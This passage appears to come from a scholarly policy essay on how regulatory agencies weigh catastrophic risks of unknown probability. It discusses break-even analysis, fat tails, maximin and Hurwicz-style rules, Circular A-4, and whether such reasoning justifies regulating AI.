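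Agencies don't use break-even analysis as often as they could. Sinden found eight EPA rules for which the known costs exceeded, or might have exceeded, the known benefits and the agency called the missing benefits important. The EPA did a break-even analysis for three of them. Sinden also cites the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, who argues that the White House has used the method selectively, to relax the cost-benefit test for the kinds of rules it favours.

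### Stating a best guess

Masur and Posner think break-even analysis stops too early. Circular A-4 tells the agency to calculate the break-even figure and then use its "professional judgment", but it doesn't say how. That judgment must rest on some belief about how large the benefit is. Masur and Posner would require the agency to publish that belief as a number, even if the number is little better than a guess, and revise it later.

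They imagine a factory that starts using a substance called X. Enormous doses cause cancer in rats, a few exposed people have developed cancer, and some workers complain of headaches, but nobody has studied X properly. Masks would cost $1 million. An economist says the benefit is zero because no study proves one. An experienced safety official thinks X is probably dangerous, and when pressed she guesses that each of 100 workers has a 1% chance of dying from it. At $6 million per death, the expected loss is $6 million. She also guesses that half of the workers will get ten headaches a year and would pay $20 to avoid each one, which adds $10,000. On these guesses, the masks are well worth buying.

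Masur and Posner call break-even calculations "idle" once an agency has made such an estimate, but this example suggests otherwise. The masks' benefits equal their costs if the chance of death is about 0.17%. Knowing this as well as her best guess, the official can see that she would be right to require masks even if her guess were too high by a factor of six.

Their approach is Bayesian, which means that the official starts with a probability based on what she already believes and adjusts it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Their second imaginary substance, Y, shows why the starting point matters. Nearly everyone thinks Y is harmless, until a study links it to cancer at the 5% level of statistical significance. This means that if Y is harmless, such a study would still find a link about one time in twenty. Suppose the official began with a 1% probability that Y is dangerous, and the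 study had an 80% chance of detecting a real danger. The probability is now

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 14%.

If she had begun at 30%, her estimate would be 87%. A second independent study with the same result would raise the 14% to 72%, so officials who disagree at first should come closer to agreement as evidence accumulates.

An agency might choose whatever guess justifies the rule it wants. Masur and Posner admit that a zealous EPA might value a headache at $1,000 and a business-friendly OSHA at one cent. They would require each agency to say how it will test its guesses and to revisit them after, for example, one year or five. The White House office that reviews rules would check which agencies guess well, trust the others less, and investigate when two agencies value the same harm differently. Under this proposal, officials writing the 2012 school lunch rules, which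 cost about $3.2 billion and had no dollar figure for benefits, would have guessed how many children would eat the healthier food and how much good it would do them. Surveys of schools and doctors could then have shown how far off those guesses were.

This is a sensible plan for school lunches, but an agency has much less evidence to learn from when a catastrophe is rare. Suppose its staff think the annual chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that the higher estimate is right falls only from 50% to about 48%, because ten such years were likely under either estimate. It would take about 220 years without a disaster to bring it down to 10%. Near misses and laboratory tests may provide more evidence, but if they don't, the agency's decision will still depend largely on its first guess decades later.

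Sinden instead concludes from the missing data that more weight should go to standards that don't require a complete tally of benefits, such as the strictest limit that industry can feasibly meet, or a level that protects health. There are good reasons to use the information an agency has, but these standards do not remove the uncertainty. Officials need to know roughly what a substance does before they can choose a level that protects health, and a limit based on feasibility may be very expensive even if the danger turns out to be trivial.

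### Does every decision imply a probability?

Phillips-Robins goes further than Masur and Posner and calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers. Like Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had probabilities even when they say they have none. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think the chance of a terrorist attack on it that day is very small, even if she insists that nobody can know the chance. An agency can't avoid such a judgment either, because doing nothing about a danger is a bet that the costs of acting would exceed the benefits.

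He also discusses a more formal argument, the Dutch book. Suppose an official will pay $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if a disaster happens, and $60 for another that returns $100 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $120 and gets back $100, so she loses $20 whatever happens. She can avoid a certain loss only if her prices behave like probabilities, which here means that they must add up to $100. Many critics reply that a sensible person would refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker cannot refuse, and that society bears the loss if she chooses badly.

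The economists John Kay and Mervyn King take nearly the opposite view. They think it is misleading to assign probabilities to catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation, and would discuss them only by telling stories about how they might happen.

Phillips-Robins is right that an agency has to choose, but its choice doesn't reveal a specific probability. An official who adopts the $10 billion rule acts as if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 60,000. Her decision is consistent with a reduction of 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 5. As Ellsberg showed with his urns, some people's choices don't fit any single probability. The Dutch book argument doesn't identify a probability either, because it tests only whether someone's probabilities are consistent with each other. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the chance of no disaster at 99% passes this test, and so does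 one who puts them at 90% and 10%.

This is why Elster's question about Norway in the year 3000 is hard to dismiss. A political scientist who gives democracy a 60% chance of surviving there until then must give the alternative 40%, but that consistency would not justify acting on the 60%. The law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, say that such figures lack "any credible epistemic warrant".

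An analyst with no evidence might try to avoid a personal guess by treating every outcome as equally likely, but her answer then depends on how she lists the outcomes. If Norway will be either a democracy or a dictatorship, democracy gets 50%. If she divides dictatorship into military rule, one-party rule and absolute monarchy, democracy gets 25%. If she adds the possibility that Norway no longer exists, it gets 20%. The probability has fallen from 50% to 20% without her learning anything about Norway. An agency that gave a new technology equal chances of being safe or disastrous could likewise raise the probability of safety by dividing safety into two kinds.

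Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is better estimates, and that rules of thumb are subject to the same human biases. That is good advice when there is evidence that could improve an estimate. When there isn't, the agency can at least check whether its decision changes across all the probabilities that informed people think plausible. If the decision stays the same, nobody needs to settle whether deep uncertainty exists. If it changes, the decision would depend on a probability that the agency has no good reason to choose over another.

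### Fat tails

Even when an agency has a probability for most outcomes, the average harm may depend almost entirely on extreme outcomes that nobody has seen. Men's heights follow a bell curve, on which extremes quickly become very rare. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and nobody has ever reached nine feet. Stock market returns have what statisticians call fat tails, which means that extremes are much more common than on a bell curve. In its best month between 1871 and 2021, the American stock market rose by 50.3%. Phillips-Robins calculates that the best monthly gain in that period would have been about 16% if returns had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread. Wars, earthquakes and the death tolls of pandemics also have fat tails.

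The economist Martin Weitzman applied this to the climate. Phillips-Robins cites an official estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 90% chance of warming the world by two to five degrees. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. The chance of more than ten degrees is less than one in a trillion if the possible values follow a bell curve, but it can be more than 1% if the curve has a fat tail. Both curves fit the official range, and scientists don't have enough observations of extreme warming to choose between them.

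Suppose a disaster could cause a loss of $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and so on without limit. An analyst finds the expected loss by multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results.

| Possible loss | Probability, thin tail | Adds to expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 3/4 | $1.50 billion | 1/2 | $1 billion |
| $4 billion | 3/16 | $0.75 billion | 1/4 | $1 billion |
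| $8 billion | 3/64 | $0.38 billion | 1/8 | $1 billion |
| $16 billion | 3/256 | $0.19 billion | 1/16 | $1 billion |
| All levels, without end | 1 | $3 billion | 1 | Infinite |

The worst cases add almost nothing to the total with the thin tail, because the probabilities fall faster than the losses grow. With the fat tail, each new level adds another billion dollars, so the total grows without limit.

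Weitzman's "dismal theorem" produces an infinite expected loss in a similar way. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. As a catastrophe pushes people's consumption toward zero, each further dollar lost therefore does more harm, and in the standard formulas the harm can grow without limit. If the probability of such outcomes falls too slowly as they become more severe, the expected harm is infinite, and the analysis implies that society should give up nearly all its income to avoid even a small chance of catastrophe.

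The usual reply is that the harm can't be infinite, because nothing worse than extinction can happen to humanity and people accept small risks of death every day for the sake of other things. An analyst can therefore put a ceiling on the loss. But the expected loss then depends on the ceiling. In the fat-tailed example, if the loss can't exceed about $1 trillion, the expected loss is $11 billion. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold increases it only to $21 billion. But if the losses quadruple at each step instead of doubling, while the probabilities stay the same, raising the ceiling by that much increases the expected loss from about $63 billion to about $2 trillion. An agency would have to choose both the ceiling and the shape of the tail, with very little evidence about either. Phillips-Robins still prefers a ceiling to giving up, but he warns agencies not to take the resulting numbers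 too literally.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Very small probabilities can dominate an analysis even with a ceiling. Before physicists built the most powerful particle accelerators, some scientists suggested there was a minute chance that such a machine would create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that would crush the Earth into a dense ball. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of $600 million. If an agency took every such suggestion seriously, anyone who could imagine a route to extinction could block a project. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

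Phillips-Robins shows why it is awkward for an agency to ignore all probabilities below some limit. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They would probably accept another tiny cut in the probability if the number of lives rose enormously again. After a million such exchanges, the chance of saving anyone is only about 1 in 22,000. Someone who rejects that final gamble has to say which exchange was the mistake, even though each one looks like an improvement.

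He finds a more practical answer in Bayesian reasoning. Most government programmes have modest effects, so an agency should doubt a claim of huge benefits more than a claim of ordinary ones. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to a claim that a programme will save 1,000 lives, but only a one-in-a-million chance to a claim that it will save 10 million. The expected benefits are then 100 lives for the first claim and only 10 for the second. This reasoning gives an agency good grounds to ignore an unsupported claim of huge benefits. It works less well for a new kind of hazard, because the agency's experience of ordinary programmes may have little relevance to that hazard. For example, an official who had seen only local outbreaks would have been wrong to dismiss every forecast of a global pandemic.

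Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to calculate expected values for catastrophic risks, but also to justify the rule in words. If an analysis depends on a tiny probability of a huge loss, the agency should be able to explain how the loss would happen and why the rule would make it less likely.

### What the White House asks agencies to do

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 asks agencies to monetize effects where they can and describe the rest. It warns that when important effects have no dollar value, cost-benefit analysis "can even be misleading". Where scientific studies disagree sharply, it allows an agency to present several plausible scenarios, but it does not say how to choose a rule when nobody can attach probabilities to the scenarios.

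The Biden administration replaced this version in November 2023. The best-known change was to discounting, which analysts use to reduce the value of future benefits so they can compare them with costs today. The 2003 version used annual rates of 3% and 7%, and the revision lowered the usual rate to 2%. Preventing $1 billion of damage 50 years from now is worth about $34 million today at 7%, $228 million at 3% and $372 million at 2%. The revision made distant harms count for more, but an agency can't use a discount rate to work out how likely those harms are.

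In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 text. The circular is guidance, and courts don't enforce the executive orders behind it, so a company can't overturn a rule merely because the agency ignored either. But an agency that skips the analysis without explanation may still struggle to convince a judge that it reasoned adequately.

Farber, the law professor who criticized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for ignoring harms it couldn't quantify, has drafted a passage on deep uncertainty for the circular. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* prints it in full. An agency that couldn't quantify the likelihood of an outcome with reasonable confidence would have to say so and explain why the outcome matters to the rule. It would also have to summarize the credible scientific evidence and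 evaluate the possible effects using methods that scientists generally accept. These duties would cover catastrophes even if their probability seemed low, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on "pure conjecture".

Farber took most of this wording from the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations on environmental impact statements, because agencies and courts already knew how to apply them. The Council withdrew those regulations in 2025, which weakens that reason for using their wording. Court decisions applying the regulations still show how such a duty works in practice.

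Unlike a numerical cut-off, his proposal would let an agency set aside a far-fetched scenario for lack of credible evidence, without inventing a probability for it. A serious hazard would stay in the analysis even if nobody could estimate its likelihood. A reviewing court could also check whether the agency left out an important study, even if the judge couldn't say what the right probability is. Officials would still have to decide what counts as credible, and they would probably disagree about that in the cases that matter most.

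For the decision, Farber would have the agency describe several scenarios and consult the budget office about how to weigh them. He lists possible methods, including one that combines the worst and best outcomes of each option, but doesn't say which is right. He tells the agency to look to its statute, which may call for caution, for instance by requiring an adequate margin of safety.

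## Should regulators choose the option with the least bad worst case?

An agency that can't say how likely its scenarios are may still know how bad each one would be. The simplest rule for using that knowledge is maximin, under which the agency picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who imagines two offers. If you take the first, someone will either give you $100 or shoot you. If you take the second, you will get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second offer because its worst case is less bad. Sunstein points out that the first might be better if the chance of getting shot were one in ten million. But you don't know the chance, and an extra $50 hardly seems worth the danger.

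### Rawls's conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it. He admitted that maximin is an unusual rule and described three features of a situation that make it sensible. The chooser can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very unreliably. She cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees her. And the options she rejects have outcomes she could hardly accept. Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three features were present to the highest degree.

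Gardiner's two offers meet all of Rawls's conditions. But suppose the prize were an operation that would save your child's life instead of $100. You still don't know the odds, and getting shot is still terrible, but now you care a great deal about the prize. Maximin gives the same answer because it doesn't take prizes into account, but the changed offer no longer meets all of Rawls's conditions for relying on it.

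In 2006 Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. Under it, the government should take precautions against the worst case when a situation meets all three conditions and the threat is in some sense "realistic". This principle is much narrower than the strong one that Sunstein called paralysing, because it applies only where taking precautions means giving up little.

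Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both qualified. He argued that the cost of stabilizing greenhouse-gas emissions, though large, was manageable for the world economy, especially compared with what climate change might cost. Sunstein finds it implausible that anyone should care "very little" about that cost, since applying maximin to the climate would probably raise energy prices sharply and increase unemployment and poverty. Gardiner has in effect relaxed Rawls's condition that the chooser hardly care about the gains at all, requiring only that the chooser care about them less than about the catastrophe. The relaxed version is more useful to a government, but applying it means comparing what precaution costs with what it prevents, which is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

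Genetically modified crops turned out to be a poor example. Sunstein says the example now looks badly out of date, and notes that strict regulation of these crops could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) makes a different objection to Gardiner's principle, arguing that several precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule. That is a reason not to treat maximin as the whole of precaution, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong where Rawls's conditions hold.

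Critics also say that the rule is trivial under those conditions, because a society that can remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1 should obviously do so. Sunstein agrees, but replies that regulators can almost never remove such a danger so cheaply. Regulators need to know whether to follow maximin when it is expensive, and Rawls's conditions were not meant for that case.

### How Sunstein's view changed

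Sunstein was at first fairly sympathetic to maximin. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thought that regulators facing such risks "might well do best to follow maximin".

A year later, Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended precautions against worst cases on three grounds. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only much later. And uncertainty is different from risk. Only the third ground depends on the probabilities being unknown. The first two are reasons to do cost-benefit analysis properly, and they would apply even if an agency knew the exact odds.

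He had become much more critical by the time of Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, where he called the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it would probably reduce well-being. In the journal's own abstract of *Maximin*, he says only that it is "not a good idea". He still found the rule attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
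- They are highly improbable, but so bad that removing them passes a cost-benefit test anyway.
- The probabilities have fat tails, so extreme outcomes are more likely than usual.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

An agency doesn't need maximin under the first two conditions. Suppose a rule costing $1 billion would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction, and the agency values extinction at a loss of $600 trillion, Richard Posner's minimum figure. The expected benefit is $6 billion, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. An agency following maximin would also adopt the rule, but it would still adopt it at a cost of $100 billion, as long as that cost was less bad than extinction.

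The rule therefore makes a difference mainly under fat tails and deep uncertainty. Sunstein warns that even then, removing the worst case may be very expensive or may sacrifice very large gains. He also sees reasons to be cautious about regulating technologies that offer a small or unknown chance of extraordinarily large benefits. He calls these benefits "miracles" and suggests that they may be the mirror image of worst cases.

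In his 2024 essay on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein develops this warning by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society loses by following maximin. He thinks officials can often answer both questions in rough terms even when they know nothing about the probabilities. Suppose that permitting a technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, while a ban would bring neither. Maximin requires the ban, because permission has the worse worst case. Sunstein would probably permit the technology, because a government can easily bear a loss of $10 million. He adds that in such cases officials might even prefer maximax, the rule that picks the option with the best possible outcome.

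This method requires officials to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, not just to rank them. They can usually do that when the outcomes are sums of money. It is harder to compare a catastrophic pandemic with the damage done by an enormously expensive effort to prevent one.

Sunstein doesn't clearly decide in the essay whether AI meets his conditions. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Such uncertainty would support maximin. But he also says that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which counts against maximin.

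In the end, Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If society takes too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which warns repeatedly that too many precautions could lead to large losses. Sunstein seems aware of the difficulty. In a note at the start, he says that readers might consider his concluding paragraphs a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

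### Softer versions of the rule

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that are less extreme than maximin. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced one of them, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. It suits bounded uncertainty, where an official can narrow a probability to a range but no further. She calculates each option's expected result at every probability in the range and judges the option by the lowest of these results.

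Weisbach explains this with a coin that may be weighted. The player knows only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%. For $50, she can buy a bet that pays $110 if the coin lands heads. At a 40% chance of heads, she can expect to get back $44, a loss of $6. At 60%, she can expect to get back $66, a gain of $16. Under the rule, she counts only the lower figure, so she refuses the bet. She also refuses the same bet on tails, because the chance of tails may be only 40%.

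Yet at least one of these bets must be good, and if the coin is fair, both are. If the player bought both, she would pay $100 and receive $110 however the coin landed. The rule would let her accept the pair, since its lowest expected result is a gain of $10, even though she would refuse either bet alone. An agency that reviews projects one at a time could make the same mistake by rejecting both a flood barrier that is useful in wet years and a reservoir that is useful in dry ones, although together they would be worth building whatever the weather.

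Gilboa and Schmeidler think it is rational to give up money on average to avoid very bad outcomes. This is more convincing when the bad outcome is a catastrophe than when it is an expected loss of $6. Weisbach doubts that people want officials to decide this way on their behalf, even if many dislike unknown odds in their own lives.

Another approach, from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, starts with the decision maker's best guess about how the world works. She then considers the worst cases under other models, giving less weight to models further from that guess. The approach requires a reasonably good first model, which an agency may not have for a new technology.

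Farber recommends a rule that also takes account of the best case. For each option, the official multiplies the value of the worst outcome by a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the value of the best outcome by 1 − α. The official then adds the two results and picks the option with the highest total. If α is 1, this is ordinary maximin, and if α is 0, only the best case counts. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule of this kind in 1951.

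Farber likes this method because it leaves officials with three questions that politicians and the public can understand. They must decide what the best outcome plausible enough to consider is, what the worst is, and how optimistic or pessimistic the government should be in balancing the two. The White House budget office could publish standard values of α, which sets that balance, and ask agencies to explain any departure from them, so that no agency would be far more pessimistic than another without a reason.

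He applies the rule to two hazards. For climate change, he takes the worst case to be the end of civilization, which he values at $1,000 trillion. (He also writes the figure as 10 to the power of 16 dollars, which is ten times as much.) He supposes that in the best case warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion, and he sets α at only 0.01. Doing nothing then has a cost of

0.01 × $1,000 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion ≈ $9 trillion,

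so he concludes that even a very optimistic government should spend heavily to limit emissions. For nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles, he thinks the possible benefits are too great to justify blocking research. He would instead study the health effects and restrict uses that might expose the public until more is known.

α, which Farber describes as a measure of pessimism, works in the calculation exactly as a probability would. An official who sets α at 0.01 gets the same answer as one who thinks the worst case has a 1% chance and the best case a 99% chance. Nicholas Stern, the British economist whom Farber quotes, allows the weight to reflect a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible. Farber calls 0.01 highly optimistic, but someone who puts the chance that warming will end civilization at one in a million would think it very pessimistic. On Farber's figures,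 doing nothing is the better choice when α is below about 0.001.

The rule is still useful because it makes officials state how cautious they are. If they would reach the same decision at every value of α that anyone would defend, they don't need to agree on a value. Farber acknowledged in a 2022 summary of his Center for Progressive Reform paper that decision science had no consensus solution for uncertain catastrophes.

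### When both options could end in catastrophe

Suppose an agency must permit or restrict a new technology and knows only the best and worst outcomes of each choice. If it permits the technology, society gains $100 billion at best and loses $1 trillion at worst. If it restricts the technology, society gains $40 billion at best and loses $50 billion at worst.

| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome | Weighted total |
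|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −1,000 | 100 − 1,100α |
| Restrict | +40 | −50 | 40 − 90α |

Under maximin, the agency restricts the technology because a worst-case loss of 50 is better than one of 1,000. Under Farber's rule, it restricts the technology when 40 − 90α is greater than 100 − 1,100α, which is true when α is above 60/1,010, or about 0.06. An official would have to give the best case almost sixteen times as much weight as the worst to permit the technology. The two rules lead to the same choice for nearly everyone, so the agency can restrict the technology with some confidence.

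But restriction may also have a terrible worst case. The technology might have stopped a pandemic, or a less careful country might develop it instead. If restriction could also lead to a loss of 1,000, its weighted total becomes 40 − 1,040α. The two options now tie under maximin, because their worst outcomes are equal. The total for permitting is higher by 60 × (1 − α) so, under Farber's rule, even an extremely pessimistic official would permit the technology as long as α is below 1, although permitting it is just as dangerous as before.

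The intermediate cases show how much depends on the worst outcome of restriction.

| Worst outcome of restricting | Maximin | Farber's rule restricts if |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | Restrict | α is above 0.06 |
| −500 | Restrict | α is above 0.11 |
| −900 | Restrict | α is above 0.38 |
| −1,000 | Indifferent | Never, unless α is 1, when it is also indifferent |
| −1,001 | Permit | Never |

Maximin switches from restricting to permitting when a single figure changes from −999 to −1,001, and no agency can estimate a catastrophe that precisely. Farber's rule changes more gradually, but it also ends up permitting. Before using either rule, an agency therefore has to ask whether only one of the options could lead to catastrophe. If both could, neither rule gives much reason for caution.

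This is partly because both rules ignore how likely the catastrophe is under each option. An official may know that a restriction makes a catastrophe less likely without knowing how likely it was to begin with. If half of all laboratories stop handling a deadly virus, for example, the chance of a leak should fall by roughly half, whatever it was before. But the worst case is still a leak, so the restriction has no benefit under maximin.

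Maxmin expected utility can take account of the reduction if the agency has a range of probabilities. Suppose the chance of losing 1,000 is between 1% and 20% if the agency permits the technology and half as great if it restricts it, and that otherwise each option brings its best outcome. The lowest expected result is −120 for permitting (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000) and −64 for restricting (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,000), so under this rule the agency should restrict the technology. If the top of the range were below about 10%, the agency should permit it. The decision again depends on a probability, but the agency needs only an upper limit.

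Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks partly because he thinks it gives no definite answer in practice. That is true of maximin when both options include a catastrophe of about the same size, but less so when an agency can show that one option's worst case is much milder, as in the first version of the example.

### Is maximin too cautious?

Economists including Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi criticized Rawls by arguing that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of bringing great wealth and welfare, and otherwise brings a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of a nearly terrible one. It would be absurd to choose the second, but maximin requires it because its worst case is less bad.

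Sunstein replies that the example supplies probabilities, whereas the case for maximin assumes there are none. Someone who refuses a gamble with unknown odds might still accept it at odds of a million to one in her favour. The reply works for pure deep uncertainty, but Sunstein also thinks regulators rarely face it. He accepts that the objection has force under bounded uncertainty. If an agency knows that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, following maximin could still mean paying almost anything to remove it.

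A more moderate rule could avoid the objection without relying on missing probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on worst cases: aversion to unknown odds, and risk avoidance, the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. The article argues that risk avoidance is the better basis for a precautionary principle, and that either reason can support a rule that gives worst cases extra weight without ignoring everything else. Such a rule would let an agency be cautious about a catastrophe with a 2% chance as well as one with an unknown chance. That seems right, since knowing the odds of a catastrophe doesn't make it easier to bear. But someone would still have to decide how much extra weight worst cases should get.

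Following maximin can also use up the money that an agency needs for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with 20 lesser but serious hazards whose probabilities run from 1% to 90%. The society can remove any of them, but only at a high price. If it followed maximin, it would spend its budget on the catastrophes first and might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard that is 90% likely.

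Sunstein suggests that a sensible society would instead limit how much it could lose. In experiments on how to distribute income, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found that most people wanted the highest average income, provided nobody fell below a decent minimum. They rejected both the highest average alone and Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off. A regulator taking the same approach would rule out intolerable outcomes where possible and then seek the greatest benefit. Sunstein admits that the experiments support his suggestion only indirectly. They also don't help regulators choose when every option might lead to an intolerable outcome.

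### Which threats are realistic?

Without some test of plausibility, anyone could defeat a proposal by inventing a worse disaster, so Gardiner counts only realistic outcomes. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, writes that all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility.

In a footnote, Sunstein calls this a conceptual puzzle. If an official can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, she can assign it some probability, but maximin is meant for cases in which she can't. He suggests that Gardiner must mean that people sometimes know a probability is trivial even if they can't say what it is.

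That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the rule depend on a form of bounded uncertainty, because the official must be able to judge whether a threat is above or below some minimum likelihood. Under maximin, she then ignores all differences above that minimum, so a threat that barely qualifies counts as much as one that is nearly certain. Her choice of minimum can easily affect the decision more than the rule does.

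It also affects which good outcomes she considers. Elster defended maximin in a 1983 discussion of nuclear power. He thought sun, wind and water were too uncertain to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein asks what probabilities Elster was implicitly assuming. Solar and wind power have since become major sources of electricity, so an official who accepted Elster's view would have left some of the best options out of her comparison.

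*Big bang, low bar* (2023), an essay on existential risk from AI, proposes that the larger the possible damage, the less plausible a threat should have to be before people take it seriously. This resembles Judge Wright's view in the lead case that a lesser risk of a greater harm can also endanger the public. The proposal is sound advice about which threats to investigate, because an investigation usually costs little compared with a catastrophe. It is less helpful for deciding whether to impose an expensive restriction, because a large enough imagined disaster can then justify the restriction with almost no evidence. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging again.

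Maximin can also mislead officials when they don't know what kinds of harm a technology might do, because they can compare only the disasters that people have thought of so far. The most familiar option may look safest merely because nobody has spent much time imagining how it could go wrong.

### Does maximin support regulating AI?

Tokson reports a "widely held view" among scholars of regulation that precaution may be justified when a new technology creates an uncertain but nontrivial risk of catastrophe. This is a fair summary, and even Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it. But Tokson also writes that policymakers in this situation can maximize welfare by following maximin. Sunstein thinks maximin usually reduces welfare. He finds it attractive under deep uncertainty, but warns about high costs and lost gains. And no one can show that maximin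 maximizes welfare when the probabilities are unknown, because its effect on welfare depends on them.

Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. Those facts match two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin, unknown probabilities and an outcome that people could hardly accept. Tokson doesn't show that AI meets the third, that society would care little about what it gave up, and Sunstein expects AI's benefits to be extraordinary. Tokson sensibly allows that regulation might be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, but maximin compares only worst cases, so it can't take that balance into account.

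He also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. If officials trust that figure, they hardly need maximin. A 10% chance of losing $600 trillion is an expected loss of $60 trillion, and under ordinary cost-benefit analysis that would justify very expensive rules if the rules worked. If officials don't trust the figure, they need some other reason to think the threat passes the test of realism.

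Maximin doesn't fit the kind of law Tokson supports either. He describes SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI, as a small step in the right direction. Such requirements might make a catastrophe less likely but could not rule one out. The worst case would be the same with or without the law, so maximin would give no reason to pass it. A halt to frontier development might have a milder worst case, but it would give up far more, and it could remove the danger only if other countries stopped too.

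Modest safety rules have a better justification than maximin. They give up little, so an official can support them without claiming that AI's benefits are unimportant. She needs only a good reason to think the rules make a catastrophe less likely, not an estimate of how likely it was to begin with. She should still be able to explain why the reduction is worth even a small loss.

### What federal agencies may assume

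Executive Order 14303, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, also affects when an American agency can base a decision on a worst case. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), tells agency employees to be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are, and to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only when these are required by law or "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

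The order gives two examples of what it is meant to prevent. One is the Fisheries Service's pessimistic forecast for the right whale, which the D.C. Circuit rejected in the lobster case. The other is a climate scenario called RCP 8.5, in which the world burns more coal by the end of the century than could ever be recovered, by some estimates. The order criticizes agencies for presenting that scenario as likely. It does not clearly prohibit an agency from describing the scenario as a worst case and explaining why it matters.

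In both examples, somebody had a reason to call the assumptions improbable. Under deep uncertainty, an agency can't say whether a scenario is likely or highly unlikely. It could argue that the restriction therefore doesn't apply, and that it must discuss the scenario because the order separately requires it to acknowledge and document uncertainties. An official who opposes precaution could argue that a scenario without a probability should be left out of the analysis. The order doesn't settle this disagreement, and its exception for anything "otherwise pertinent" is broad enough to help either side.

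The order also governs only an agency's use of science, not the rest of its decision. The weight an agency gives to a disaster's worst case is mostly a policy choice, even if the disaster's likelihood may be a scientific question. An agency could therefore report the evidence neutrally and still use Farber's rule with a high α, if its statute allows that much caution. If a statute demands a margin of safety, the statute overrides the order.

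Agency heads can ask the White House budget office for a waiver, and they decide for themselves whether the order covers actions concerning military affairs, national security or homeland security. Private parties can't enforce the order in court. Its main effect will probably be inside the agencies, where each head must have a senior political appointee run a process for handling alleged violations. A scientist who bases an analysis on a catastrophe of unknown probability may have to persuade that appointee before a court reviews the rule.

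## Must an agency follow what most experts believe?

When a government scientist fears a catastrophe and the political appointee she answers to does not, American law usually lets the agency side with the appointee, even if most scientists in her field agree with her, as long as the agency gives adequate reasons. Vermeule would let an agency toss a coin when the evidence favours neither option, but he would give it much less freedom when a panel of experts has voted.

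### Vermeule's rule

In *The Parliament of the Experts*, Vermeule (2009) asks whether an agency can rationally disagree with a unanimous expert panel on a question of fact, causation or prediction, and on what grounds. He also asks whether the agency must follow the majority when a panel is divided, and whether courts should limit an agency's freedom to choose among experts or to depart from a consensus.

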